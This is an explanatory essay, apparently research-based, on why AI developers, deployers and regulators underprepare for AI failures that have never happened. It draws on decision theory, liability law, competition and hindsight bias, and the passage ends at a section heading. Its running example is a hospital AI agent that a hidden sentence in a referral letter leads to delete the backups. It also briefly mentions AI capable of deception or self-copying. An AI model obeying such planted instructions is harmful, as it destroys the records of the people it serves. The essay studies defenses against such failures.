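# Why organizations underprepare for AI failures that have never happened before

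## What an unprecedented AI failure is, and what would count as preparing too little

An unprecedented AI failure is one that researchers have predicted or produced in tests and that could cause serious harm, but has not yet done so in the real world. Companies that build AI, organizations that use it and governments that regulate it must decide how much to spend on defenses against such failures. Because they have no past cases of harm to study, they have to rely on arguments, experiments and comparisons with other industries. Critics often complain that they wait for the first disaster before acting. Whether that is fair depends on what they could have known beforehand and how much the defenses would have cost.

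Suppose a hospital is about to hand its record-keeping to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A tester discovers that a sentence hidden in a referral letter can make the agent delete the hospital's backups. No hospital has yet lost its backups this way. Fixing the flaw would take two engineers three months and delay the launch by the same amount of time. The managers can fix it now, or they can launch and watch for trouble. Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts advised on, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

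### Incidents, near misses and precursors

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or unauthorized effects outside a test, such as the July 2026 event involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents by a set list of harms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires an AI incident to lead, directly or indirectly, to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Its most serious category is the AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

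A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck or late intervention, did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so anyone who counts only incidents will leave them out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, including "level of risk materialization", which is how close to harm an event must come before someone has to report it.

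A precursor is an early, minor event that shows part of the chain leading to a larger failure. If the hospital's agent obeyed a hidden sentence telling it to rename a folder, that would be a precursor, because the agent followed the hidden instruction but did nothing destructive. If the agent tried to delete the backups and a technician happened to cut the connection in time, that would be a near miss.

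A failure also looks newer the more specifically it is described. Hospitals have lost records to faulty software before, but in the example none has lost them because of a sentence in a referral letter. A critic who wants to show that managers had fair warning will describe the failure broadly, and the managers' lawyer will describe it narrowly.

Preparedness means the measures people take before an event to prevent it, detect it or limit its damage. *Preparedness* (2017), from the United Nations' disaster-risk office (UNDRR), defines the term as the capacity to anticipate, respond to and recover from "likely, imminent or current disasters", through measures such as contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises. That definition fits unprecedented failures poorly, because it doesn't list prevention and few people could honestly call a failure "likely" when it has never occurred.

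### How much evidence stands behind a failure

Some unprecedented failures have been predicted but never observed. An engineer at the hospital might reason, without testing it, that an agent which reads letters could mistake a letter's contents for orders. Other failures have occurred in tests, as in the tester's experiment. Such an experiment shows that an AI system can fail in this way, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use or how much damage would follow. Still others have occurred in a different industry but not yet in AI. Operators of aircraft and chemical plants have trusted automatic controls for too long, and a hospital clerk might do the same with an agent. These precedents show that the damage is real, but someone still has to show that the same mechanism applies to AI.

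Computer security already has a working scheme of this kind. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the catalog began labeling each technique by its evidence in September 2025. "Feasible" techniques work in a research setting, "demonstrated" ones have succeeded in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" ones have been used by an attacker in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on these labels that helps users prioritize between emerging and mature threats. The scheme has no label for a danger known only from argument. A security team short of money could also set the filter to "realized" and never look at the rest, so by default it would wait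 for an incident before preparing.

Weak evidence also makes probabilities hard to estimate. Economists often use "risk" for cases with known odds, such as car accidents, and "uncertainty" for cases where no frequency exists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, found this division within AI. Estimates for cybercrime can rely partly on past cases, but estimates for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, are hard to calibrate because there are no historical base rates.

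An organization cannot determine how often a failure will occur from a clean record alone. If each deployment has a chance *p* of producing the failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* deployments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.3% and *n* at 1,000, that is about 5%. A thousand deployments without the failure therefore make a rate much above 3 in 1,000 implausible, but they are consistent with any lower rate. This calculation also assumes that the deployments are similar, which may not be true of a new model or a new use.

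### Who could act in advance

A developer trains the AI model, and a deployer uses it in a product or in its own operations, as the hospital does. A regulator sets and enforces rules for both. Before any incident, the developer could test the model for the failure, train it to ignore instructions buried in documents, or hold back the release. The deployer could deny the agent permission to delete anything, keep a copy of the backups offline and rehearse a shutdown. The regulator could require such tests, decide who pays for damage and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) urges countries to agree on a common reporting format now, because aligning their systems later would be costly and inefficient.

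Saeri and colleagues asked the experts in their survey to rate responsibility on a five-point scale, taking into account who ought to act, who is able to and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. People affected by AI systems received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would often act too late, or on too small a scale, to stop the gravest harms. They also warn that responsibility spread across many parties can end up with none of them. A hospital, for example, can keep offline backups but cannot retrain the model, so a charge of underpreparation should say who could have prepared and how.

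### Three yardsticks for "underprepared"

An organization that spends nothing on a danger may still be adequately prepared, because the danger may be unlikely or the defense useless. Calling it underprepared requires a standard for how much it should have done, and three are available.

By one standard, an organization prepares too little if it forgoes a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would avoid. American courts call this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who stated it in a 1947 case. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the injury, *P*, times the loss, *L*. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment around such a calculation. A city must decide whether to employ an operator for its new drawbridge through the winter, when debris might lodge under the bridge and cause a flood.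 The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring the operator breaks even if the probability of a flood is 10% a year. At 15%, the expected loss is $150,000, and the operator saves the city an average of $50,000 a year. At 5%, the operator costs $50,000 a year more than the expected loss. These figures assume that the operator would prevent every flood. If the operator could prevent only half, the break-even probability would be 20%.

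Nobody can estimate *P* with confidence for an AI failure that has no known frequency, but the formula can still be used in reverse. The hospital's managers can calculate how likely losing the backups would have to be for the fix to be worthwhile, then ask whether they can honestly believe the actual chance is lower.

By another standard, an organization has prepared too little if it left cheap precautions undone. Applying this standard doesn't require a precise probability, because a precaution that costs very little is worth taking even against a remote danger. Day, a marketing professor, and Dennis, a management consultant, give an example in an essay on what they call the paradox of preparedness. In 2015, after interviewing officials and supply-chain experts, Dennis's team warned New Zealand businesses that a pandemic could cut the country's long supply lines. The team recommended that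 companies find out which suppliers and transport links were at risk, make low-cost preparations and watch for early signs. By Dennis's account, neither the government nor the private sector made noticeable changes, and when the coronavirus appeared five years later it was too late. Dennis is describing his own team's warning and gives no figures for what the measures would have cost, and he concedes that his dense report was easy to set aside.

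The cost of cheap measures also adds up. The 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about were condensed from 1,725 risks in earlier frameworks. Taking a $10,000 precaution against each of the 1,725 would cost more than $17 million. An organization that skipped one cheap measure may have been choosing sensibly among hundreds, so the case that it prepared too little is strongest when the measure guards against many failures at once, as offline backups do.

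The remaining standard compares effort before and after an incident. If an organization multiplies its spending after an incident from which it learned little, it was probably spending too little before or is spending too much now. According to testimony in the drawbridge experiment, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. If we assume for simplicity that each of those years would have brought a flood under the new bridge, the yearly probability of a flood is 5 in 60, or 8.3%. One more flood year raises it to 6 in 61, or 9.8%, and the amount worth spending on precautions rises from about $83,000 to about $98,000. A city that went from spending nothing to spending several hundred thousand dollars would be reacting to something other than the new information, perhaps to the vividness of the damage, a habit psychologists call probability neglect.

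This standard can mislead because organizations can learn a great deal from a first incident. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers hold up to six months' worth of computer chips. Earthquakes were already a known risk there, but according to Day and Dennis, the company learned how vulnerable its just-in-time deliveries made it to shortages of critical parts. A jump in effort is strong evidence of earlier neglect only where tests or precursors had already revealed what the incident later confirmed.

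### How hindsight bends the yardsticks

People usually apply all three standards after something has gone wrong, when they know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more probable and easier to foresee than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski measured its effect on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to a half-hour recording about the drawbridge. Some heard a planning hearing held before any flood. Others heard nearly the same testimony presented as a trial after a flood, and were told to judge only from what the city had known beforehand. In the hearing group, 24% thought the operator was worth hiring, while 57% of the trial group held the city liable for not having hired one. A judge's request to imagine other outcomes made no significant difference.

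The students decided alone, unlike a jury, but the bias appears well beyond this experiment. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a modest mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect is less reliable in any single setting. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments that founded the field. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed.

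*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* explains that psychologists divide the bias into components that can occur separately. Each can distort a different yardstick. When people feel that the event was inevitable, they overestimate *P*, and a precaution that once looked wasteful now looks worthwhile. When they feel that it was foreseeable, the one correct warning stands out from all the warnings that came to nothing, and neglecting a cheap measure looks inexcusable. When they misremember their own earlier judgment, they think they learned less from the incident than they did, so a reasonable jump in effort looks like an admission of guilt.

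Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people might also underestimate the risk of events that have not yet happened, a "foresight bias". If so, it was the students at the hearing who misjudged the flood risk. The experiment cannot settle this, because the fictional flood has no true probability. A fair verdict on an AI developer or a hospital has to be based on documents that predate the incident, such as test results, budgets and written warnings, including warnings that proved wrong.

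### What the experts think is at stake

Saeri and colleagues recently surveyed experts to put numbers on these dangers, risk by risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. The 272 participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilization-scale damage to things like democratic norms.

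The experts gave estimates for two futures. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Under "pragmatic mitigations", in which everyone makes cost-effective efforts, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 dropped below 5%.

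Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to expect these figures to be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no forecasting record, and in earlier research such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters did. Some participants volunteered, and worried people may be more likely to do so. Each participant also rated the fields they were most immersed in. The scale puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths. The 18 probabilities cannot be added together, because one catastrophe could fall under several headings. The organizers report that the panel's answers are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, which still leaves room for a large error.

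For dangerous capabilities, the panel's estimates imply that pragmatic mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe costs at least $100 billion, that reduction is worth at least $10 billion over five years, or $1 billion if the panel's figures are ten times too high. The survey gives no cost to compare with this benefit, because the experts did not judge which defenses would work or what they would cost, and each may have had a different set of "pragmatic" defenses in mind. The benefit is also spread across the whole world, so a developer that paid for the defenses would receive only part of it.

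## Theory: when waiting for an incident makes sense, and for whom

A developer that pays for a defense but receives only part of its benefit has a motive to put it off. But even an organization that bore every loss itself would sometimes do better to wait, because many predicted failures never happen and it can learn from a first incident which defense to buy. Economists and statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when waiting is better. The answer depends largely on whether a mild incident is likely to come before a severe one, and on how much anyone can infer from the lack of incidents so far.

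### What a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital's agent has processed 1,000 referral letters without deleting a backup. By the earlier calculation, a deletion rate much above 3 in 1,000 is implausible. The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate for any number of independent letters, *n*. By convention, statisticians set this bound at the deletion rate, *q*, that would produce no deletions in *n* letters only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

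Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. A surgeon with 60 clean operations, for example, cannot rule out a complication rate of 5%. The bound is less reassuring for a widely used system. If a country's hospitals process a million letters a year, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 deletions a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean letters.

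The bound should not be treated as an estimate, though, because the true rate may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that analysts who base decisions on upper bounds to be cautious may get bad results. If a deletion costs $100,000 and the hospital expects another 1,000 letters, the bound implies an expected loss of $300,000, even if the agent cannot fail this way. The paper recommends that analysts combine the record with everything else they know and carry the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

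The rule also requires comparable trials, and AI developers break that condition with every release. Suppose older models handled 950 of the 1,000 letters and the current model handled only 50. The older models had no means of sending commands to the backup system, so they would have left a clean record even if they obeyed hidden sentences. Only the current model's 50 letters count, which raises the upper bound from 0.3% to 3/50, or 6%. When the hospital installs the next model, the count of relevant letters returns to zero.

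*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that the more data engineers have on the previous system, the more slowly their estimate will approach the new system's true failure rate. Suppose an analyst starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely and counts the old models' 1,000 clean letters as evidence about the new model. If the new model fails once in its first ten letters, the analyst's estimate rises only to 0.2%. An analyst who ignored the old record would estimate 17%.

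Discarding all the old evidence is wasteful if the new conditions are probably no worse than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a driverless car's clean winter record in one city supports its safety there in summer. Adverse conditions made up 14% of winter driving scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted for only as much as about 120 clean summer ones, and additional winter driving eventually added almost nothing. The car itself stayed the same, whereas a new AI model usually has greater abilities and often wider access than the last, and its developer would struggle to justify 90% confidence that it is no more dangerous.

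Tests of a single, unchanged system can also be too similar to one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares two ways of interpreting a growing run of tests without failures. An assessor who assumes that the tests are independent becomes steadily more certain that the system is safe. One who doubts their independence, and makes the worst assumption consistent with those doubts, gains confidence more slowly and eventually starts to lose it, because a very long run without failures may mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

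### The option value of waiting

A clean record proves little, but a decision-maker may still learn something important by waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the prospect of learning more gives flexibility value in itself when one of the choices is irreversible. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

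*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) applies the argument to a tract of land that a planner can develop now, develop later or preserve. Suppose a dam would be worth 60 in the next period, while the wild valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The valley's average value is 50, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. If the planner instead waits to learn the valley's value, they can build if it is 0 and preserve it if it is 100, which yields 80 on average. The difference of 20 between 80 and 60 is the option value of waiting, so building at once makes sense only if having the dam a period earlier is worth more than 20.

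The option value is never negative, because a planner who waits can still do whatever seemed best at the start. But as Fisher points out, it exists only because the planner is assumed to learn something in the meantime. A hospital that launches its agent and keeps no logs learns little while it waits, so the option value is small.

In Arrow and Fisher's case, waiting means not damming the valley. They concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict the damaging activity. An AI company that launches a system and postpones the safeguards is doing something closer to building the dam, so it can't justify the delay by citing option value unless it shows that the safeguards would be harder to undo than the launch.

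Waiting for an incident sometimes makes sense. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors waiting and one that favors acting early. The sunk cost of a defense is a reason to wait, because a power company that installs scrubbers cannot get its money back if the pollution later proves harmless. Irreversible damage is a reason to act early, because greenhouse gases remain in the atmosphere for many years even if they prove worse than expected. Both kinds occur in AI, where a company cannot recover the money it spends rebuilding data centers against a threat that never appears, and cannot recall the copies of a model once it has published the parameters for anyone to download.

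Economists have argued over how general the effect is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than they had recognized but can fail when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

### A model of waiting for a warning shot

People who wait to prepare for AI failures often hope to learn from a warning shot, a limited incident that they would take as evidence of a much larger danger. A simple model shows how much the case for waiting depends on getting one. Suppose a hazard is real with probability *p* and, if real, causes a loss *L*. With probability *w*, a survivable incident comes first and causes a loss *l*, after which the organization installs a defense. The defense works fully and costs *c* no matter when the organization buys it.

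An organization that acts now pays *c*. One that waits pays nothing if the hazard isn't real. If the hazard is real, it pays *l* + *c* after a warning, or *L* without one. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*[*w*(*l* + *c*) + (1 − *w*)*L*]. Acting now is better when *c* is smaller than that, which rearranges to:

*c*(1 − *pw*) < *p*[(1 − *w*)*L* + *wl*]

Let *p* be 0.1, *L* be $1 billion and *l* be $10 million. If a warning is certain, the most worth spending on defense now is about $1.1 million. If the chance of a warning is 90%, the figure rises to about $12 million, nearly eleven times as much, and at 50% it is about $53 million.

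The model assumes that the organization knows all these quantities, bears all the costs, and faces the hazard only once. It also assumes that defenses are perfect, but few are. The table shows the most that is worth spending now, in millions of dollars, on different kinds of imperfect defense. A partial defense prevents half of every loss. A misdirected defense has a 50% chance of guarding against the wrong failure, although a warning would show which failure to guard against next. A defense that is hard to undo, such as a badly designed law, costs another $10 million if the hazard turns out not to be real.

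| Chance of a warning | Perfect defense | Partial defense | Possibly misdirected defense | Defense that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 12 | 6 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 53 | 27 | 26 | 44 |

The difficulty of undoing a defense reduces the amount worth spending on it most when a warning is likely. The risk of being stuck with the defense reduces that amount by more than four-fifths when the chance of a warning is 90%, but by less than a fifth when the chance is 50%, because the danger of a loss without warning then matters much more than regret over the spending.

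The most questionable number is *w*, the chance that a mild incident happens first and that people notice it, understand it and respond in time. If a warning comes 90% of the time but the organization heeds it only half the time, the most it is worth spending on a perfect defense is about $59 million instead of $12 million. Some hazards give no mild warning. Pindyck describes environmental damage that is barely noticeable until it passes an unknown threshold and then becomes severe. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, adds the problem of latency, where the harm appears years after its cause, too late for trial and error to help.

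An organization can improve its chances of getting a warning it can survive by deploying AI on a small scale first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for driverless cars in which a small initial deployment limits the risk, and safe operation gradually justifies a larger one. The hospital could start by giving its agent the records of a single ward. Starting small helps only with failures that would show up at that scale.

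An organization can also learn about a hazard from a test instead of an incident. If a warning is 90% likely and the defense costs $12 million, defending now and waiting both cost about $12 million on average. A test that revealed for certain whether the hazard was real would cut that average to $1.2 million, because the organization would pay for the defense only one time in ten. The test would be worth buying at any price up to about $10.8 million.

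### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people greatly overrated their ability to choose the right defense in advance. In *Risk and Safety*, he and Adam Wildavsky, a software engineer, contrast two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harm, which requires knowing what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to stop it without making things worse. They think it is often impossible to know that much. Resilience means building up general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, organizational capacity and communication, and using them to recover from problems nobody foresaw.

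The argument is strongest when the list of predicted dangers is long. Suppose an organization faces 100 of them, each with a 1% chance of being real and each able to cause a loss of $200 million. The total expected loss is $200 million. A separate defense against each danger, at $5 million apiece, would cost $500 million, so the organization should buy none of them. But a $60 million recovery system that halved every loss would prevent $100 million in losses on average and provide some protection against dangers missing from the list.

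Money spent on safety also has other uses, some of which save lives. Wildavsky and his coauthor cite an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15% raise reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Precautions can also create new dangers. According to Contemporary Thinkers, an online guide to political writers, Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they knew much less about. Similarly, a hospital that rejects a well-studied AI agent because of a laboratory result might end up with one that nobody has tested.

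Wildavsky did not think accidents refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He defended it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident began, and saw the accident as a reminder that risk is part of life.

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky held that resilience was usually better, but agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes conditions so precarious that a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. It says people would then need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". Resilience is thus a good answer to the hospital's problem if the hospital keeps offline copies of its backups, but a poor answer to an AI system that could disable the means of recovery.

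Lawmakers face a similar choice between prevention and response. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts this choice first among seven factors in the design of AI laws. It also underlies the dispute over how much evidence AI policy needs.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Recovery is of limited use if people can no longer change the technology that caused the harm. David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that this is normal. Early on, when a technology is easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

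*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology becomes harder to control the longer it is in use. People and institutions adjust their behavior to it, and interest groups form around its continued use and obstruct efforts to control it. A hospital could switch off an agent on the first day after a few meetings. Three years later, it may have let its records clerks go and signed contracts that depend on the faster service.

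The case for waiting weakens if delay makes a defense more expensive. If the price rises fivefold by the time a warning arrives, and the chance of a warning is 90%, the most it is worth spending now rises from $12 million to about $20 million. If the hazard has a one-in-ten chance of being real and a warning is certain, a tenfold price rise removes the advantage of waiting, because the organization would pay ten times as much one time in ten and would also suffer the warning incident. A falling price matters much less. If the price halved, the most it is worth spending now would drop only from $12 million to $11.4 million, because an organization that waits seldom has to buy the defense.

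The dilemma is less severe for the failures discussed here, since researchers have already predicted them or produced them in tests, so people are only partly ignorant early on. People also need not lose control all at once, and Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that they could easily correct after a mistake. For the hospital, that might mean keeping a manual procedure in working order. The dilemma still gives a reason to take some precautions before the evidence is good, especially those that keep later ones practical.

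### When the possible loss has no clear limit

The calculations so far assume a known loss. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009 that for some catastrophes the expected loss may have no upper limit. Suppose a loss of at least 10 has a 1-in-10 chance, a loss of at least 100 has a 1-in-100 chance, and so on. Each tenfold increase in size adds about as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total keeps growing as analysts include larger disasters. If each tenfold increase instead cut the chance a hundredfold, the additions would shrink quickly and the total would approach a limit. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the chances shrink slowly, as in the first case.

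Weitzman expected fat tails because people who have seen only a few outcomes do not know how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that ignorance makes extreme ones more probable. He combined this with a common economic assumption about how badly people fare as their consumption approaches zero. He concluded that the expected benefit of protecting the future is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. On this view, a failure's lack of precedent is a reason for more precaution.

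William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that the harm of ruin grows without limit as consumption falls toward zero. Pindyck later argued that once that harm has a ceiling, a risk with thin tails can justify more spending than one with fat tails. Without a ceiling, the same reasoning would require a government to spend nearly all its income on preventing a climate catastrophe, and nearly all of it again on preventing pandemics and asteroid strikes, which is impossible. Weitzman accepted that analysts must set some limit on the loss, and he did not recommend spending everything. His point was that their answers depend heavily on where they set the limit.

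Pindyck draws a related distinction in his earlier paper. The possibility of a catastrophe justifies stronger action because it raises the average benefit of acting. If that average stays the same and nothing is irreversible, uncertainty can even justify a weaker policy.

A large finite loss is enough to make small probabilities matter. Johnson calculates that a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone on Earth is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. He takes the odds from a safety review of an American particle accelerator that opened in 2000, which critics feared might create matter able to destroy the planet. The reviewers put the risk in one model at no more than 1 in 10,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson contrasts it with the one-in-a-million chance of a single death that often prompts American regulators to act against private companies. But 1 in 10,000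 was an upper bound, which the reviewers later lowered to 1 in 100,000, so Johnson's figure is an upper limit on the expected deaths.

An organization also needs to be much more confident of getting a warning when the possible loss is larger. In the earlier model, with a 90% chance of a warning, it was worth spending about $12 million to avoid a possible loss of $1 billion. If the loss were $1 trillion, the chance of a warning would have to be 99.99% for that amount to stay the same. It is hard to see what evidence could give anyone that much confidence about a failure that has never happened.

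### Who pays for the loss

In the model, a single organization pays for the defense and suffers the loss. Suppose instead that a developer would cause the same $1 billion loss, mostly to strangers, but has only $100 million to compensate them. With a 90% chance of a warning, society should spend up to $12 million on the defense, while the developer should spend only about $2.1 million. A $5 million defense would therefore be worth buying for society but not for the developer's shareholders. If the warning incident is likely to happen to a competitor, the developer's figure falls to about $1.1 million, because it would learn from the incident at no cost.

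An organization that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and might also spend too little on running it safely.

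The size of the effect depends on the liability rule. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $3 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard saves society $10 million on average. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, up to its assets. A company with $50 million in assets would save only $500,000 on average, and only a company with more than $300 million would save more than the safeguard costs. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take due care. If due care means buying the safeguard, the purchase removes the company's liability entirely, so any company with more than $150 million will buy it. Shavell proved that negligence rules generally have this advantage. The advantage is doubtful for an unprecedented failure, because courts have little established practice to help them decide what due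 care would have been.

A judgment-proof company, one that couldn't pay the damages it might owe, has little reason to buy the liability insurance that some reformers propose as a remedy. In Shavell's example, 70 percent of the premium for full coverage would go toward losses the buyer would never have had to bear. No company, not even the largest AI developer, could pay damages for millions of deaths. Johnson concludes that the prospect of paying damages is very unlikely to change anyone's behavior before a disaster of that kind.

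People who don't buy a product have less protection from the harm it causes than customers do. If a vendor loses a hospital's backups, the hospital can sue, and other hospitals will hear about it and buy elsewhere. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that such market forces add to the pressure of liability when a product harms its buyers. Someone hurt by a cyberattack that a stranger carried out with an AI model was never the developer's customer, so they can't put pressure on it by buying elsewhere.

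### Why competitors wait

Competition can lead developers to prepare too little even when they agree about the danger. Suppose two developers must each choose between spending three months on a defense and releasing immediately. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one builds the defense, it earns 30 and its rival earns 70. Each undefended release also damages the industry's reputation, which costs each developer 5, and it costs outsiders 50.

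If both defend, each ends up with 50. If both release immediately, each ends up with 40 and outsiders lose 100. Yet each does better by releasing immediately whatever the other does, because it gets 65 instead of 50 if its rival defends and 40 instead of 25 if its rival doesn't. Both would be better off under a rule that made them defend.

The outcome changes if a developer would lose more than 20 from its own undefended release, perhaps because its customers would leave after an accident. Defending is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The theory therefore predicts that neglect will be worst where being first matters most and where most of the victims are people who have no dealings with the developer.

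Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds several of these conditions among developers of the most advanced systems. He describes a race for market share that threatens companies' survival and rewards lopsided research spending. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can use many of its results without paying. The developers also share a reputation, so an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt careful and careless companies alike. Trout has a professional interest in concluding that insurance could help, but the incentives he describes don't depend on that conclusion.

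### Why prevention earns no credit

Inside an organization, the person who decides on a defense often gains little when it works. In their 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman describe a choice managers face when output falls short: they can press people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Pressing people raises output immediately, while improvement first takes time away from production and raises output only later, so managers under pressure cut it.

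For a while the cut seems to work, because equipment and skills deteriorate slowly. Then output falls, the pressure increases, and managers cut improvement work again. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap. They found that managers in it tended to blame lazy or undisciplined workers, because workers' effort was easier to see than the decay of the process.

Their cases concerned problems such as defects and breakdowns, which eventually show up in the figures, but a defense against an unprecedented AI failure may never produce a visible result. If a hazard has a 10% chance of being real, then nine times out of ten nothing would have happened even without the defense, and an observer can't tell those cases from the one in which the defense worked. Job changes make this worse. If a failure has a 10% chance of occurring over ten years and managers move on after four, about 96% of those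 who skip the defense will leave before anything goes wrong, and they may receive a bonus for the money they saved.

### Errors and bad incentives

One way to tell a mistake from a response to bad incentives is to imagine changing either what the decision-maker knows or what they stand to lose. If better information alone would change the decision, the delay is a mistake. Managers make this kind of mistake when they treat the clean record of weaker models as proof that a stronger one is safe, assume that a survivable warning will come first without asking why it should, or blame workers for the failures of a process that management has given too few resources.

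Groups can also err even when each member is fairly careful. Suppose ten developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. There is a 65% chance that at least one will make that mistake, and one release may be enough to cause the harm. Trout lists this tendency for the most optimistic judgment to prevail as one of the industry's problems, along with overconfident founders.

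If decision-makers would choose differently only if they had to bear the whole loss, they underprepare because of their incentives. This is true of the judgment-proof developer, the company that lets a competitor have the first accident, the manager who will have left by the time the failure occurs, and the two developers racing to release, who might each understand the danger perfectly. More research on the hazard would do little to change their behavior, because they already know that most of the loss will fall on other people.

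## Laboratory experiments on rare and unfamiliar risks

An experimenter can remove most of these bad incentives by making participants pay for their own losses. Even then, many people leave themselves exposed to rare dangers, particularly ones they have never seen happen. Psychologists have studied why, using tasks that range from button presses to imaginary storms. Some findings have held up much better than others.

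### Dangers people have not seen

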